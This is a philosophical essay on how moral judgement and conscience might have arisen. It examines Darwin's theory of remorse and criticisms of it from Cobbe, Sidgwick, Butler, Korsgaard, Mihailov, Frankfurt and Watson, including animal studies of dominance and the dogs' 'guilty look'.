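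These statements are compatible. Water that cools one degree at a time eventually turns to ice, and a gradual increase in memory might likewise produce something that animals with less memory lack entirely. Whether it does depends on the definition of a moral being, which requires the ability both to compare one's past motives and to disapprove of one of them. Memory makes the comparison possible. Darwin can derive disapproval from memory and instinct only if disapproving of a motive is nothing more than feeling dissatisfied at having followed it. The most serious objections to his account all concern that assumption.

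### The hive bees

Darwin thought that an intelligent social animal might develop a morality different from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought such a creature would still have a conscience, because an "inward monitor" would tell it that it would have been better to follow one impulse than the other.

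Darwin sent advance copies for review to three people, including Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women's rights. Her essay "Darwinism in Morals" appeared in April 1871. Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe* that Cobbe accepted that human bodies had evolved but thought Darwin had made morality depend on circumstances. She held that murder is absolutely wrong and would have been wrong even if our history had left us feeling that it was a duty.

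Darwin replied to Cobbe within days in a letter his wife wrote for him, *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe* (1871). He argued that even among the bees, the principle of acting for the good of the community would still rule. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended him along the same lines the following year, in a review of Cobbe's collected essays. According to Stone, Sidgwick argued that different circumstances call for different actions, while the basic principle of promoting the general welfare stays the same.

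Darwin's account did not satisfy Cobbe, who denied that the right act is always the useful one. She claimed that certain tribes kill some of their members because the tribe could not otherwise survive, yet recognise that the killing is wrong. She later added that people feel a clear duty to preserve the lives of the old and the sick, although this goes against the interest of the community as Darwin understood it. Sidgwick also came to doubt Darwin's definition of the general good as the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health. In *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice* (1876), he objected that, by this definition, high fertility would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual endowments.

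Much of this dispute concerns what is really right, and Darwin's psychology could be correct even if he was wrong about that. A bee that condemned herself for sparing her brother would be judging her own conduct, even if her judgment was mistaken. Sidgwick made a related point in the 1876 essay, arguing that it is absurd to distrust the moral faculty merely because it developed from something more primitive, since the same reasoning would discredit every other faculty, including those we used to discover evolution.

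In 1872 Sidgwick raised a more awkward difficulty for Darwin when he remarked that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin quoted this in his revised edition and doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects intelligent creatures to be gentle. But Sidgwick had also raised the possibility that a bee with a human intellect would question the social instinct itself and ask whether its brothers have to die. In Darwin's explanation of remorse, the intellect only recalls the past, and the judgment comes entirely from the social instinct. A creature that could also judge its social instinct would be using its intellect in a way that this explanation leaves out.

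The science writer Arabella Buckley at first agreed with Darwin but later offered a different answer to Cobbe. She wrote in 1881 that ants and bees are devoted to the community but have no feeling for one another as individuals, whereas vertebrates do. Stone takes this to imply that a human conscience would not let us sacrifice a brother for the good of the hive. Buckley's reply is better than Darwin's because it appeals to what human sympathy is like instead of defending the bees. But it works only as far as that sympathy extends, and Darwin thought that for most of history people had sympathized only with members of their own tribe.

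### Grudges, regrets and the right of an instinct

Darwin's explanation requires the social instincts to outlast their rivals, but he wrote in a footnote that one rival, enmity, seems to be perhaps the most persistent of all feelings. In the main text, he had listed vengeance among the passions that are temporary by nature. Suppose a man who has hated his neighbour for twenty years finds him helpless in a ditch one night, feels a moment's pity and pulls him out. By morning he no longer feels the pity, but he still hates the neighbour. According to Darwin's argument, he will then be dissatisfied with himself for having been kind.

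Darwin accepted this for early human beings. He thought a primitive conscience was unlikely to reproach a man for injuring his enemy, and more likely to reproach him for not taking revenge. He doubted that the social instincts alone would ever have led anyone to return good for evil, which he thought also took reason, instruction and the love or fear of God. This may well be true as history, but the man who pulled his neighbour out of the ditch might belong to any period. He might lie awake wishing he had walked on, while still thinking he had been right to stop. If that is possible, then his dissatisfaction with what he did is distinct from his judgement of it.

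Darwin could answer that such a man has two lasting feelings, and that sympathy and regard for other people's opinion are also at work beneath his hatred, as no doubt they often are. But a person can also be dissatisfied with an act without judging it wrong when nobody else is involved. A climber who has dreamed for years of reaching a certain summit turns back an hour below it because of pains in his chest. At home he can hardly remember the pain, while his ambition is as strong as ever, and he is bitterly dissatisfied. He may still be certain that he was right to turn back, because he knows that the pain seems trivial now only because it has stopped. He can infer very little about how much a motive should have counted from how faintly he remembers it.

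Darwin also wrote that a man will feel no keen regret if a harmful desire still seems as strong as the social instinct when he recalls it, though he will be uncomfortably aware that other people would disapprove if they knew. But someone who betrayed a friend for a love affair, is still in love, and would not undo it might say without hypocrisy that it was wrong. Darwin can credit the man with knowing what his friends would say, but that isn't quite what the man means, since he might think the betrayal wrong even if all his friends had told him to go ahead.

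Cobbe had already seen the general difficulty. *Miss Cobbe's Essays* (The Spectator, 1872) quotes her at length on it. She granted that if good will always returned after an unkind act, Darwin could explain the part of repentance that concerns the injured person. She thought good will might always return in the gentlest people, but doubted that it did in mankind as a whole. She also objected that pity alone could not explain the "soul-shaking terrors" of remorse. Then she asked what *right* one instinct has against the other if selfish and social instincts alternate from hour to hour.

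In his revised edition, Darwin answered the complaint about terror. He said that remorse seems to relate to repentance as rage does to anger, or agony to pain, and that it is not strange that disobeying an instinct as strong as maternal love should cause the deepest misery. This adequately explains the intensity of remorse, but it does not answer the question about right, and deeper misery would not answer it either. In 1883 Cobbe still refused to retract her view that general acceptance of his doctrine would mean the end of virtue.

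The best-known modern criticism, Korsgaard's (2010) *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, centres on the same question. Korsgaard credits Darwin with trying to explain how a creature could come to be moved by the thought that it ought to do something, which his recent followers neglect. Biologists who find the beginnings of morality in the helpfulness of apes explain only why animals have kindly motives. But Korsgaard argues that Darwin's explanation fails, because a desire is not one we ought to obey just because it lasts. Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, quotes her requirement for any such explanation, that whatever makes an action wrong must also be what moves us to avoid it.

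Darwin's description of resisting temptation shows how hard this requirement is for him to meet. He wrote that we resist either because the social instinct or some custom happens to be stronger at that moment, or because we have learned that the social instinct will seem stronger later and that we would suffer for having gone against it. A man who stays in the river for either reason is not staying because it would be wrong to leave. In the first case, he is moved by sympathy, which at least responds to the woman's danger, but he need not think about what he ought to do. In the second, he stays to avoid suffering later.

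The objection also counts against Darwin's account as psychology, because people don't reliably treat their lasting desires as authoritative. The climber doesn't, and neither does the man with the grudge. So a defender can't answer the objection by saying that Darwin was doing natural history and had only to explain why people feel that lasting desires deserve obedience, not show that they do. There may still be no better natural history available. Korsgaard's own suggestion, that early humans turned the instincts of dominance against their own impulses, is openly speculative, and Mihailov objects that low-ranking animals mostly hold back for fear of punishment.

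### Darwin on the word "ought"

Darwin explained "ought" in only a few lines. He wrote that the word "seems merely to imply the consciousness of the existence of a rule of conduct", however the rule arose. People once insisted that an insulted gentleman ought to challenge the offender to a duel. People also say that a gun dog such as a pointer ought to point, and that it fails in its duty and acts wrongly if it doesn't.

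Darwin's examples count against his view. A historian of duelling can know that the rule existed without thinking that anybody ought to have obeyed it, and even a gentleman of the time could know the rule and despise it. Darwin had also said a few pages earlier that no dog is a moral being, so a pointer can't act wrongly in the sense in which the man at the river thinks that he did. The pointer breaks its owner's rule, but it need not have any view of that rule.

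People also sometimes judge an act wrong before any rule forbids it. Darwin called slavery a great crime and added in the same sentence that even the most civilised nations had not regarded it as one until quite recently. The first people to think it a crime must have done so while the rules of their society permitted it. Darwin might reply that such a person is conscious of a rule he has made for himself. He did imagine a man whose sympathy, self-command and reasoning had developed so far that he could declare himself the supreme judge of his own conduct. But Darwin's account would then need to explain how someone comes to adopt a rule that nobody taught him and that his neighbours reject.

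Darwin attributed moral progress to reason. He wrote that as small tribes unite into larger communities, each individual would see by the simplest reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to all the members of his nation, including those he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier prevents him from extending them to all nations and races. This "ought" goes beyond both the sympathies he already has and the custom of his tribe, which was to care for the tribe.

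## The authority of a judgement and the strength of an impulse

Frances Power Cobbe asked what right one instinct has against another, a question Joseph Butler had tried to answer almost 150 years earlier. In sermons on human nature published in 1726, Butler imagined an opponent who compares people with animals. The opponent argues that an animal acts according to its nature by following whichever instinct is strongest at the moment. People have instincts too, and conscience is just one more motive beside them, so a man acts according to his nature when he follows his strongest motive. Virtuous people therefore have no business blaming the ambitious or the dissolute.

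Butler replied that his opponent was using "nature" too loosely. If the word covers every motive people have, then anger is as natural as a parent's affection, and someone torn between the two both follows and contradicts his nature whatever he does. If it means the strongest passions, it only describes what people do. Neither sense can guide anyone, so Butler looked for a third.

### The animal in the snare

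Suppose that an animal follows the smell of bait into a snare and dies there. Butler thought that it acted naturally, because its whole nature led it to satisfy its appetite. Now suppose that a man foresees certain ruin and rushes into it anyway for the sake of a present pleasure. He also follows his strongest desire, but Butler held that he acts against his nature. The argument runs:

1. The man's action is unnatural.
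2. It is not unnatural merely because it goes against his cool self-love (his reasonable concern for his own interests). If he had resisted, he would have gone against his appetite, which is equally a part of him, and nobody would call that unnatural.
3. It is not unnatural because it goes against his strongest desire, since his appetite was the strongest.
4. So self-love must be superior to appetite in some way other than strength.

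Butler compared this superiority to the difference between power and authority in civil government. A mob may have the power to free a prisoner from the courthouse, but it has no authority to acquit him. Appetite can likewise overpower self-love without having authority over it.

Butler's opponent could reject the first premise and insist that the man's appetite was simply stronger. But he would then find it hard to explain how people talk about such episodes afterwards. A carpenter who has gambled away the tools he needs for work on Monday usually calls himself a fool, rather than reporting that his desire to gamble was stronger.

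The example concerns prudence, though, and it is fairly clear why prudence should outrank appetite. When the carpenter considers his interests coolly, he counts the pleasure of gambling along with everything else he wants, whereas his appetite is for that pleasure alone. This explanation doesn't extend to morality, because the man at the river may have served his interests very well by running. If he still acted against his nature, some other principle must outrank both his fear and his self-love.

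Butler thought that this principle was conscience, or reflection. It approves or condemns a person's motives as well as his actions, whether or not he consults it. Butler admitted that interest and passion often prevail over conscience, but wrote that if its power matched its authority, it "would absolutely govern the world". The invented figures for the man's fear and concern in the earlier example measured only the power each had over him.

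Butler also denied that kindness has authority merely because it is natural. People are naturally disposed to compassion, which he thought good, but also to looking after themselves. He argued that kindness, considered only as natural, can no more be a law to us than selfishness can. He would therefore have rejected Darwin's theory of remorse even if Darwin had shown that the social instincts always last longest.

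Butler's explanation of where conscience gets its authority is less persuasive. He thought God had given people each of their faculties for a purpose. He wrote that we can no more doubt that shame is there to prevent shameful actions than that our eyes are there to guide our steps. Someone who thinks conscience evolved can still say it has a function, but if its function was to help our ancestors leave more descendants, that gives it no obvious right to govern us. Butler's distinction between power and authority doesn't depend on his explanation, however, just as people can tell a court from a mob even if they disagree about what makes a court legitimate.

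### The question that Kant's borrower asks

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, writing some sixty years after Butler, traced the authority of morality to reason. In one of his best-known examples, a man badly needs money. He knows he will never be able to repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. He wants to make the promise, but in the passage Mihailov quotes, he still has "enough conscience" to ask himself whether it is permissible to get out of difficulty in this way.

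A man tempted to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it already knows how badly he needs it. Kant thought he should ask whether everyone in need could act on the same principle. If they all did, no lender would believe such promises, so nobody could use one to get a loan.

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) develops Kant's view into a general account of how acting from instinct differs from governing oneself. She thinks every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is an object that the agent perceives or imagines as attractive or repellent in some way. The principle determines what the agent does about it. A cat has the principle of chasing small scurrying things, so it perceives a mouse as something to chase. A person who has the principle of helping those in need perceives someone's need as an incentive to help.

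A non-human animal's principles are its instincts. Korsgaard thinks that instincts give the animal an automatic sense that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than triggering the response mechanically. She compares this to the way a person takes something to be a reason. The smell of a baking pie can make someone salivate and walk to the kitchen, but only the walk is an action, because he takes the smell to be a reason for it.

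She also counts some learned behaviour as "instinct". After a puppy has met a porcupine and a beehive, it sees both as things to avoid. It has acquired a new principle through intelligence, her word for the ability to learn from experience, but it still acts on that principle without examining it. By her definition, then, a creature can have an excellent memory and learn a great deal, yet still act only from instinct. The memory that Darwin added to his swallow therefore matters less than he supposed.

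Besides intelligence, a rational animal has an awareness of the *grounds* of its actions. An animal in a rising river is conscious of the water as something to flee. A rational animal can also be conscious that it is afraid and that its fear inclines it to run. This awareness gives it some distance from the fear, since it can think about the fear as well as the water. It can then ask whether to run, or in Korsgaard's words, "But should I?", and act on the answer. She calls this whole capacity normative self-government.

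She argues that belief works the same way. An animal that has learned to connect a rustle in the grass with a snake will expect a snake when it hears a rustle, whereas a person can ask whether the rustle is good evidence. The comparison helps because hardly anyone thinks the strength of an expectation settles whether it is reasonable. A roulette player may feel overwhelmingly sure that red is due after ten blacks. If he wonders whether the ten blacks are any reason to expect red, he is asking about the evidence, not about how sure he feels.

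The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in his commentary *Universality and the Reflective Self*, points out that Korsgaard's account needs a kind of freedom, as well as awareness of an impulse, for the question to arise. A patient with a tremor may watch his hand shake and know exactly what causes it, but he doesn't ask whether to go along with the shaking. The man in the river can ask whether to go along with his fear only if he thinks that what he does next is to some extent up to him.

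### From authority to self-government

If the man's judgement is to show that he has this capacity, Korsgaard needs an argument that nothing less would do. One can be put together from her account:

1. To judge an impulse wrong is to think that one ought not to act on it.
2. Whether one ought to act on an impulse is a different question from how strong it is or how long it lasts.
3. So a creature that only registers the strength and duration of its impulses cannot judge any of them wrong. It must be able to ask whether an impulse gives it a reason to act.
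4. To ask this, it must be aware of the impulse as the ground of what it is inclined to do, and must be able to hold back from it.
5. It must also be able to act on the answer, because otherwise it would not really be asking what to do.
6. A creature that can do all this has normative self-government.
7. So only a creature with normative self-government can judge an impulse wrong.

The first two premises are strong, and Butler's example supports the second. The fifth is more doubtful. A severely depressed man may see clearly that he ought to answer a friend's letter and be unable to start. Korsgaard can reply that he has the capacity to act on such thoughts but his illness is blocking it. She can add that a creature that had never been moved by any "ought" would be like the historian of duelling, who knows the code but doesn't accept it. This reply is reasonable, but some philosophers believe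 that judging and being moved are separate abilities. If they are right, the argument shows only that the man needs reflection, and his ability to act on what he decides is separate.

The third premise is also stronger than it seems. Korsgaard concludes that a creature must be able to ask about its reasons because measuring impulses is not enough. Critics who think she makes morality too intellectual reject that conclusion. Her own account also poses a difficulty, since she allows that an animal can have an automatic sense that a situation calls for flight. Some animal might then have an equally automatic sense that its own flight had been out of place, with its past conduct as the incentive and a kind of discomfort or disapproval as the response.

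Korsgaard could say that such an animal would respond to its flight as the puppy responds to the porcupine. It would find the memory repellent, but it could not ask whether the flight deserved that reaction. The man at the river really is different, because he can wonder whether he is being too hard on himself and change his mind. But this shows only that he can examine his judgement, and he might have made it before examining anything. Korsgaard treats which creatures fit her categories as an empirical question, though she believes that only human beings are rational in this sense.

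### Dominance turned inward

If self-government is so different from instinct, it is puzzling how any animal came to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution, the most basic issue concerning morality and evolution is the capacity to be guided by judgements about how people ought to act. In the 2010 lecture in which she criticised Darwin, Korsgaard offered a speculative answer that draws on Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud.

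Both men had a grim view of the conscience. According to Mihailov's summary, they traced guilt to human aggression, which people turn on themselves when they cannot hurt anyone else. Korsgaard was interested in their idea that one part of the mind holds down some of the strongest impulses in the rest. She suggested that this structure came from dominance hierarchies, the rankings that settle which animal in a group gets first access to food, water or mates.

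A hierarchy saves animals from fighting over everything. A low-ranking animal that wants a piece of fruit leaves it for a superior, often without being threatened. Korsgaard thought this "looks like authority", because the animal seems to be responding to the other's standing and not to immediate danger. She noted that in some species animals inherit their rank, and that a hierarchy may go unchallenged for long periods. She also thought a well-trained dog obeys its owner because it recognises a relationship in which it is supposed to follow orders, not out of fear.

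Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, had already given a human example of responding to authority. A philosophy department requires its students to take a logic course. One student takes it because she sees that logic is useful, another because she is afraid of not getting her degree, and a third because it is required. Only the third is responding to the department's authority as such. Korsgaard was explaining the views of Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century philosophers who thought that authority requires the power to impose sanctions, but that a good person obeys the law because it is the law. So an authority's power to punish does not show that everyone who obeys it does so from fear.

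Korsgaard suggested that our ancestors became rational when they began to exert "a kind of dominance" over themselves. Animals already restrained themselves when stalking prey, but restraint out of regard for rank extends to food, mates, water and fights. An animal that applied such restraint to itself would have had to control a wide range of its instincts, and Korsgaard thought that this would deepen its awareness of its own mind. Once it noticed its potential motives as motives, it would have needed some way of deciding which to act on.

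On this account, the power to judge instincts grew out of an instinct but is no longer one. This may seem an odd claim for a Kantian, and it is risky for her. J. David Velleman observes that, in Freud's theory, people obey moral requirements only because of incentives that appeal to their inborn drives, not because the requirements deserve obedience. This tends to debunk the authority that Kant claimed for morality. If the man on the bank is only cringing before an inner superior, Butler would say that he has found another power in himself, not an authority.

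However, a judgement's origin in fear doesn't have to undermine its authority. A boy may learn his multiplication tables only because he is frightened of his teacher, and later come to see for himself that seven eights are fifty-six. Velleman reports that the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and John Deigh similarly think conscience may have rational authority even if it comes from a separate part of the personality, which people form by identifying with others, as Freud described. But the boy could eventually check his answer by counting, and Korsgaard would have to explain how people could check a moral judgement.

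### Macaques, baboons and dogs

Mihailov doesn't dispute that people govern themselves by thoughts about what they ought to do. He argues that dominance among animals is too unlike authority to be the origin of this capacity.

His main evidence is a 1984 experiment by Christopher Coe and Leonard Rosenblum on low-ranking male macaques. When the experimenters put the dominant male in a transparent box, from which he could watch the group but not interfere, the low-ranking males kept away from the females. When the experimenters took him away altogether, the same males immediately approached the females and began to mate. When the dominant male came back, they bared their teeth widely at him in submission.

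In the first condition, the males restrained themselves when the dominant male could see them but not reach them, which seems to support Korsgaard. But he might be out of the box later, and they stopped restraining themselves once he was gone. Coe and Rosenblum took the toothy greeting as an implicit admission that the males had broken a social code. Mihailov thinks this reading is ambitious, because a male that expects trouble has good reason to appease a stronger one whether or not he thinks he has done anything wrong.

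The experiment can't show that the macaques had no respect for rank as such. Schoolchildren often misbehave when the teacher leaves the room, even though many of them know the rule still applies. But if the macaques did respect rank as such, at least a few would probably have gone on behaving, and Mihailov reports no sign of that. The presence of an animal that might hurt them can explain all the restraint they showed.

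Other observations support the same conclusion. Young rhesus monkeys and apes ignore rank until their third or fourth year and then learn it mainly through punishment. The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote that young males need only one or two harsh lessons about approaching females, after which any adult male can drive them off with a glance. So a subordinate who gives way to a glance may still be acting out of fear, because earlier beatings have taught him what the glance means. One female baboon groomed a lower-ranking male behind a boulder, with only her head showing, so that the dominant male could see her but not what she was doing.

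De Waal also described a chimpanzee colony in which a male called Nikkie became leader with the help of an older male, Yeroen. When the two quarrelled, a third male, Luit, began a display, hurling stones and branches. Nikkie hurriedly made up with Yeroen and then displayed in front of Luit, who submitted. If Luit had deferred to Nikkie's standing rather than his strength, the quarrel would not have given him an opening. Human politicians also exploit divisions among their rulers, but people can still think of a weak government as legitimate. Nothing in the story suggests that Luit thought of Nikkie in that way.

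Korsgaard's trained dog raises a similar problem. Many owners say their dogs look guilty after a misdeed, which would suggest that the dogs judge themselves by a rule they have absorbed. To test this, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz in 2009 had owners forbid their dogs to take a piece of food and then leave. Either the dog ate the food or the experimenter removed it. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. The scolded dogs showed more of the "guilty look" whether or not they had eaten the food, and the innocent ones among them showed it more intensely. Horowitz concluded that the look was best understood as a fearful response to scolding.

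Her result left open whether dogs might look guilty without a scolding. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action...*, tested 96 dogs in four groups of 24. Half of the dogs ate the forbidden food, usually a piece of ham, and the experimenter took it away from the other half. In each half, some owners came back to find food in its place and others found none. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them, and then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food.

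| | Food in place on return | No food on return |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten the food | 15 of 24 accused | 11 of 24 accused |
| Dog had not eaten the food | 11 of 24 accused | 15 of 24 accused |

None of these figures differs significantly from the 12 expected by chance. Altogether, owners accused 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the food and 26 of the 48 that had not. The study measured the owners' guesses, so it could have missed signs that they didn't notice. Ostojić and colleagues also warn that the experimenter's presence may have made the dogs forget the command, and that hesitant dogs may have taken it as permission when she tapped the floor to draw their attention to the food.

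But such hesitation was rare. Most of the dogs that had the chance ate the food promptly once their owners were gone, unlike the dogs that Darwin and Agassiz credited with something like a conscience, though here a stranger was in the room. This gives no support to the idea that the dog has begun to apply the command to itself. It doesn't refute Korsgaard's description of how a dog obeys an owner who is present, however, since an animal might respect a command without feeling guilty later.

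Mihailov considers a further reply that Korsgaard could make, which is that dominance becomes authority only after an animal has internalised it, so it doesn't matter that the original lacks the right features. This reply has some force, because the macaques were free once the dominant male had left, whereas an animal that had internalised its superior would never be free of him. The more external dominance depends on surveillance, the more it changes when the surveillance becomes internal. Mihailov answers that Korsgaard chose dominance because it resembled authority, and that without the resemblance she needs another reason to think that internalising it would produce authority. An inner watcher might explain why people restrain themselves when they are alone, but it doesn't yet explain why they think the watcher is right.

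### Working together

Mihailov adds that the history of our species makes it unlikely that humans internalised dominance more deeply. Early human foragers came to depend on one another for food to an extent unknown in other primates, and the evidence he cites suggests that their societies were fairly egalitarian. So hierarchies were probably weakening when, on Korsgaard's hypothesis, humans were internalising them.

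Mihailov thinks collaboration is a more promising place to look for the origin of self-government. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that genuine normative guidance could come only from members of a group discussing and formulating commands together. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that early humans began to think of themselves as members of a group with shared aims, and to hold one another to the expectations that went with membership. Mihailov points out that this suits Korsgaard's own theory of practical identity, which holds that people find reasons in their descriptions of themselves. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as a mother accepts that a mother must do certain things.

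Suppose two people are driving a deer towards a gap in the rocks, and one leaves his place to chase a hare. His partner may be no stronger than he is and unable to punish him, but she can still complain that he let her down. He may accept the complaint because he would have made it himself in her place. This is much closer to what the man at the river thinks than anything in the macaque experiment, because the man condemns himself for failing a companion who was counting on him and can no longer retaliate.

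But Mihailov's alternative is only a sketch. He doesn't test it against the kind of evidence he uses against dominance, and it raises a similar worry. A member of a group may do his share only because he fears exclusion. To explain authority, Mihailov has to show how that fear became the belief that the others would be right to complain, and it is easier to describe this change than to say what caused it.

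### What gives a judgement its authority

Butler's distinction wouldn't be affected if one account of how people came to think about what they ought to do failed. However that thinking began, "ought" does not refer to the strength of an impulse. The man at the river could learn exactly how strong his fear and his concern were, both then and now, and still not know whether he should have stayed. Knowing how long each feeling lasts would not tell him either, as the example of the climber who turned back below the summit showed.

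Korsgaard also claims that the authority comes from reason, specifically the agent's own will. In *The Sources of Normativity* she describes three other accounts of this authority from modern philosophers. For Hobbes and Pufendorf, an obligation comes from the command of someone with legitimate authority over us. Realists hold that there are facts about what we ought to do, and that moral claims bind us when they state those facts correctly. Hume and others thought we should look at our moral nature as a whole, including its sentiments, and ask whether we have reason to accept its demands. Defenders of all these views can agree with Butler that the strongest motive may not be the one to follow.

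Authority may also lie partly in other people. Korsgaard's *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* discusses Stephen Darwall's view that someone who makes a demand on another person assumes she has the authority to bind him by it. If the woman in the river had called out for the man's hand, she would have given him a reason that rests on that authority. That evening, he might then think he had failed to respect her claim on him, without having asked whether everyone could act on his principle.

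Philosophers have also long doubted whether reason alone can tell him what to condemn. Katsafanas explains in *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche* that Hegel thought Kant had failed to derive any definite ethical content from the bare idea of autonomy, and that Nietzsche agreed. The false promise is a favourable case for Kant, because promising would collapse if everyone abused it. It is less clear what would collapse if everyone ran from floods. Kantians reply, among other things, that nobody could reasonably want a world in which no one ever helped him, but that argument relies on what people want and need as well as on the form of their principles.

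The man on the bank can judge himself without first settling where authority comes from. Someone who shows his driving licence to an impostor in police uniform mistakenly takes the impostor to have authority. Similarly, the man may take his judgement to have authority even if Butler, Kant and Korsgaard are all wrong about its source, and even if nothing has authority. We need to explain how he came to treat some considerations as entitled to settle what he does. People might develop that tendency without being taught it, and in that respect it would be like an instinct. But they would still use it to ask a question that they could not answer by finding out which of their impulses was strongest.

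## Disapproving of one's own desires

The man's judgement might be simpler than Korsgaard supposed. Perhaps to judge an impulse wrong is just to want not to have it, or to want not to act on it. This would explain how someone can oppose the strongest impulse he feels, without appealing to a special kind of authority. He would need only desires, including some about his other desires.

### Shaftesbury on liking and disliking one's motives

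The third Earl of Shaftesbury, an English philosopher, proposed something close to this in *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue or Merit*, which he included in his collected writings of 1711, fifteen years before Butler's sermons. By an "affection" he meant any attitude for or against something. He thought any animal could be good if its affections led it directly to promote the good of its species. In his view, an animal that behaves gently only because it fears its keeper is as bad as ever.

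Shaftesbury reserved virtue for human beings because he thought only they are conscious of their own affections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lord Shaftesbury* (2002) gives the example of someone who loses a fair competition and wants to harm the winner. When he becomes aware of this desire, he dislikes it. In Shaftesbury's words, the affection has become "the Subject of a new Liking or Dislike". He thought we can't contemplate motives and remain neutral, just as we can't look at shapes and colours without finding some beautiful and others ugly.

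Shaftesbury also held that the sense of right and wrong is as natural to us as affection. If so, the man on the bank may have an untaught disposition to dislike cowardly motives, which a defender of the central argument has to rule out. But the man cannot dislike a motive until reflection brings it to mind, and Shaftesbury thought that a virtuous creature also needs a notion of the public interest. On his view, then, the judgement combines a natural feeling with abilities that are not feelings.

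Shaftesbury admitted that the new liking can itself be corrupt, as when someone secretly admires a pirate after hearing of his exploits. Suppose that this admirer goes to sea and is ashamed of his own reluctance to rob. Like Shaftesbury's virtuous person, he dislikes one of his own affections, but it is the wrong one. Shaftesbury could call this dislike wrong only because he had another standard, the good of humanity, for judging the likings themselves.

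### Frankfurt's two addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known modern form in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as a desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a wish not to want to smoke. Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act.

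People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might even make sure beforehand that he couldn't. By contrast, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition, and he thought that nobody counts as a person without such volitions.

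Frankfurt illustrated the point with two addicts who always give in to their craving. One, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and has tried everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt thought this explains how the unwilling addict can say that the force moving him is not his own, although the craving is obviously his.

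The other addict is what Frankfurt called a wanton. He too may want the drug and also want to refrain, and he may plan cleverly how to get it, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt counted very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, though he mostly stipulated this rather than argued for it.

The earlier table of invented numbers left out the man's thought that his concern *should* have prevailed. With this distinction, Frankfurt can at least add his wish that it had prevailed.

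### Wanting to be rid of pity

That wish is not yet a moral judgement. Frankfurt wrote in a footnote that people need not evaluate their desires from a moral point of view and may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought.

A bailiff who earns a fee for every eviction might often pity the families and give them another week, which costs him money. Like the unwilling addict with his craving, he wants to be rid of his pity and to be moved by his desire for the fee instead. Yet he does not think that pity is wrong, and he may even suspect that it is the best thing about him.

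A surgeon might also want to be rid of her pity, because it makes her hands shake and she believes she owes her patients a steady hand. Shaftesbury likewise thought that excessive pity makes people incapable of giving help. Both the surgeon and the bailiff want to be rid of their pity, but only the surgeon wants this because of what she thinks she ought to do. To find out whether someone judges a desire wrong, we have to ask why he wants to be without it. If the reason is that he thinks he ought not to act on it, we have used his judgement to explain his wish, and still have not explained the judgement.

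Someone can also judge an act wrong without having the matching second-order desire. The man who betrayed a friend for a love affair, and would not undo it, may be glad his love moved him and still think the betrayal was wrong. A defender of the theory could insist that he must faintly wish he had been moved otherwise. Perhaps he does, but the only reason to insist on it is that the theory requires it.

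### Watson's objection

Gary Watson raised a more general difficulty, which concerns even second-order desires that have nothing to do with morality. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain by forming a second-order volition in its favour. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why that volition should count as the addict's own side of the conflict:

1. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
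2. Someone can be indifferent to whether one of his desires prevails, including a second-order one.
3. So adding a second-order volition to a conflict may only add another contender.
4. A third-order desire in favour of that volition would not help, because he could be indifferent to it too, and so on without end.

A dieter may want a cake and also want not to be moved by that desire. She may also find her self-denial tiresome and wish she cared less about resisting it. This last desire is of a higher order than the others, but that doesn't make it wiser or more truly hers.

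Frankfurt anticipated the regress, writing that nothing except common sense and fatigue prevents someone from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could end the series without being arbitrary, because a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson answered that merely refusing to go any higher is arbitrary, and that if the commitment does settle the matter, then commitment is the important notion and the orders of desire are secondary.

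Frankfurt largely accepted that he had to explain commitment. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures and checked the result can reasonably stop, without being arbitrary, once he is confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, someone may commit himself to a desire because he expects that further reflection would not change his mind. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with his desires, meaning that he has no inclination to change them. Since this satisfaction is not another desire, it does not need a further desire to endorse it.

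These replies probably stop the regress. But a sum has a right answer, so a confident person can still get it wrong, and Frankfurt offered no comparable standard for desires. The bailiff could become wholehearted about losing his pity. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. In Aldous Huxley's novel, the state conditions people from before birth to be content with the lives it has planned for them, so they could easily be satisfied with their desires at every level.

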